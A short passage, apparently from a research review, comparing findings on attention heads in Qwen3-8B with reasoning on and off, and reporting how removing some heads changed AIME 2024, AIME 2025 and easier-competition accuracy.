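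Both groups also examined Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and off. Park and colleagues found no heads that were active only with reasoning on, but many that were active only with it off. Removing some of these raised accuracy with reasoning off from 30.0% to 36.6% on AIME 2024 and from 13.3% to 20.0% on AIME 2025, a gain of two problems each time. It also lowered accuracy on the easier competition from 67.4% to 61.4%. If the removed heads include those that attend to the empty block, removing them may have restored some reasoning. Comparing the two lists of heads would easily check this.
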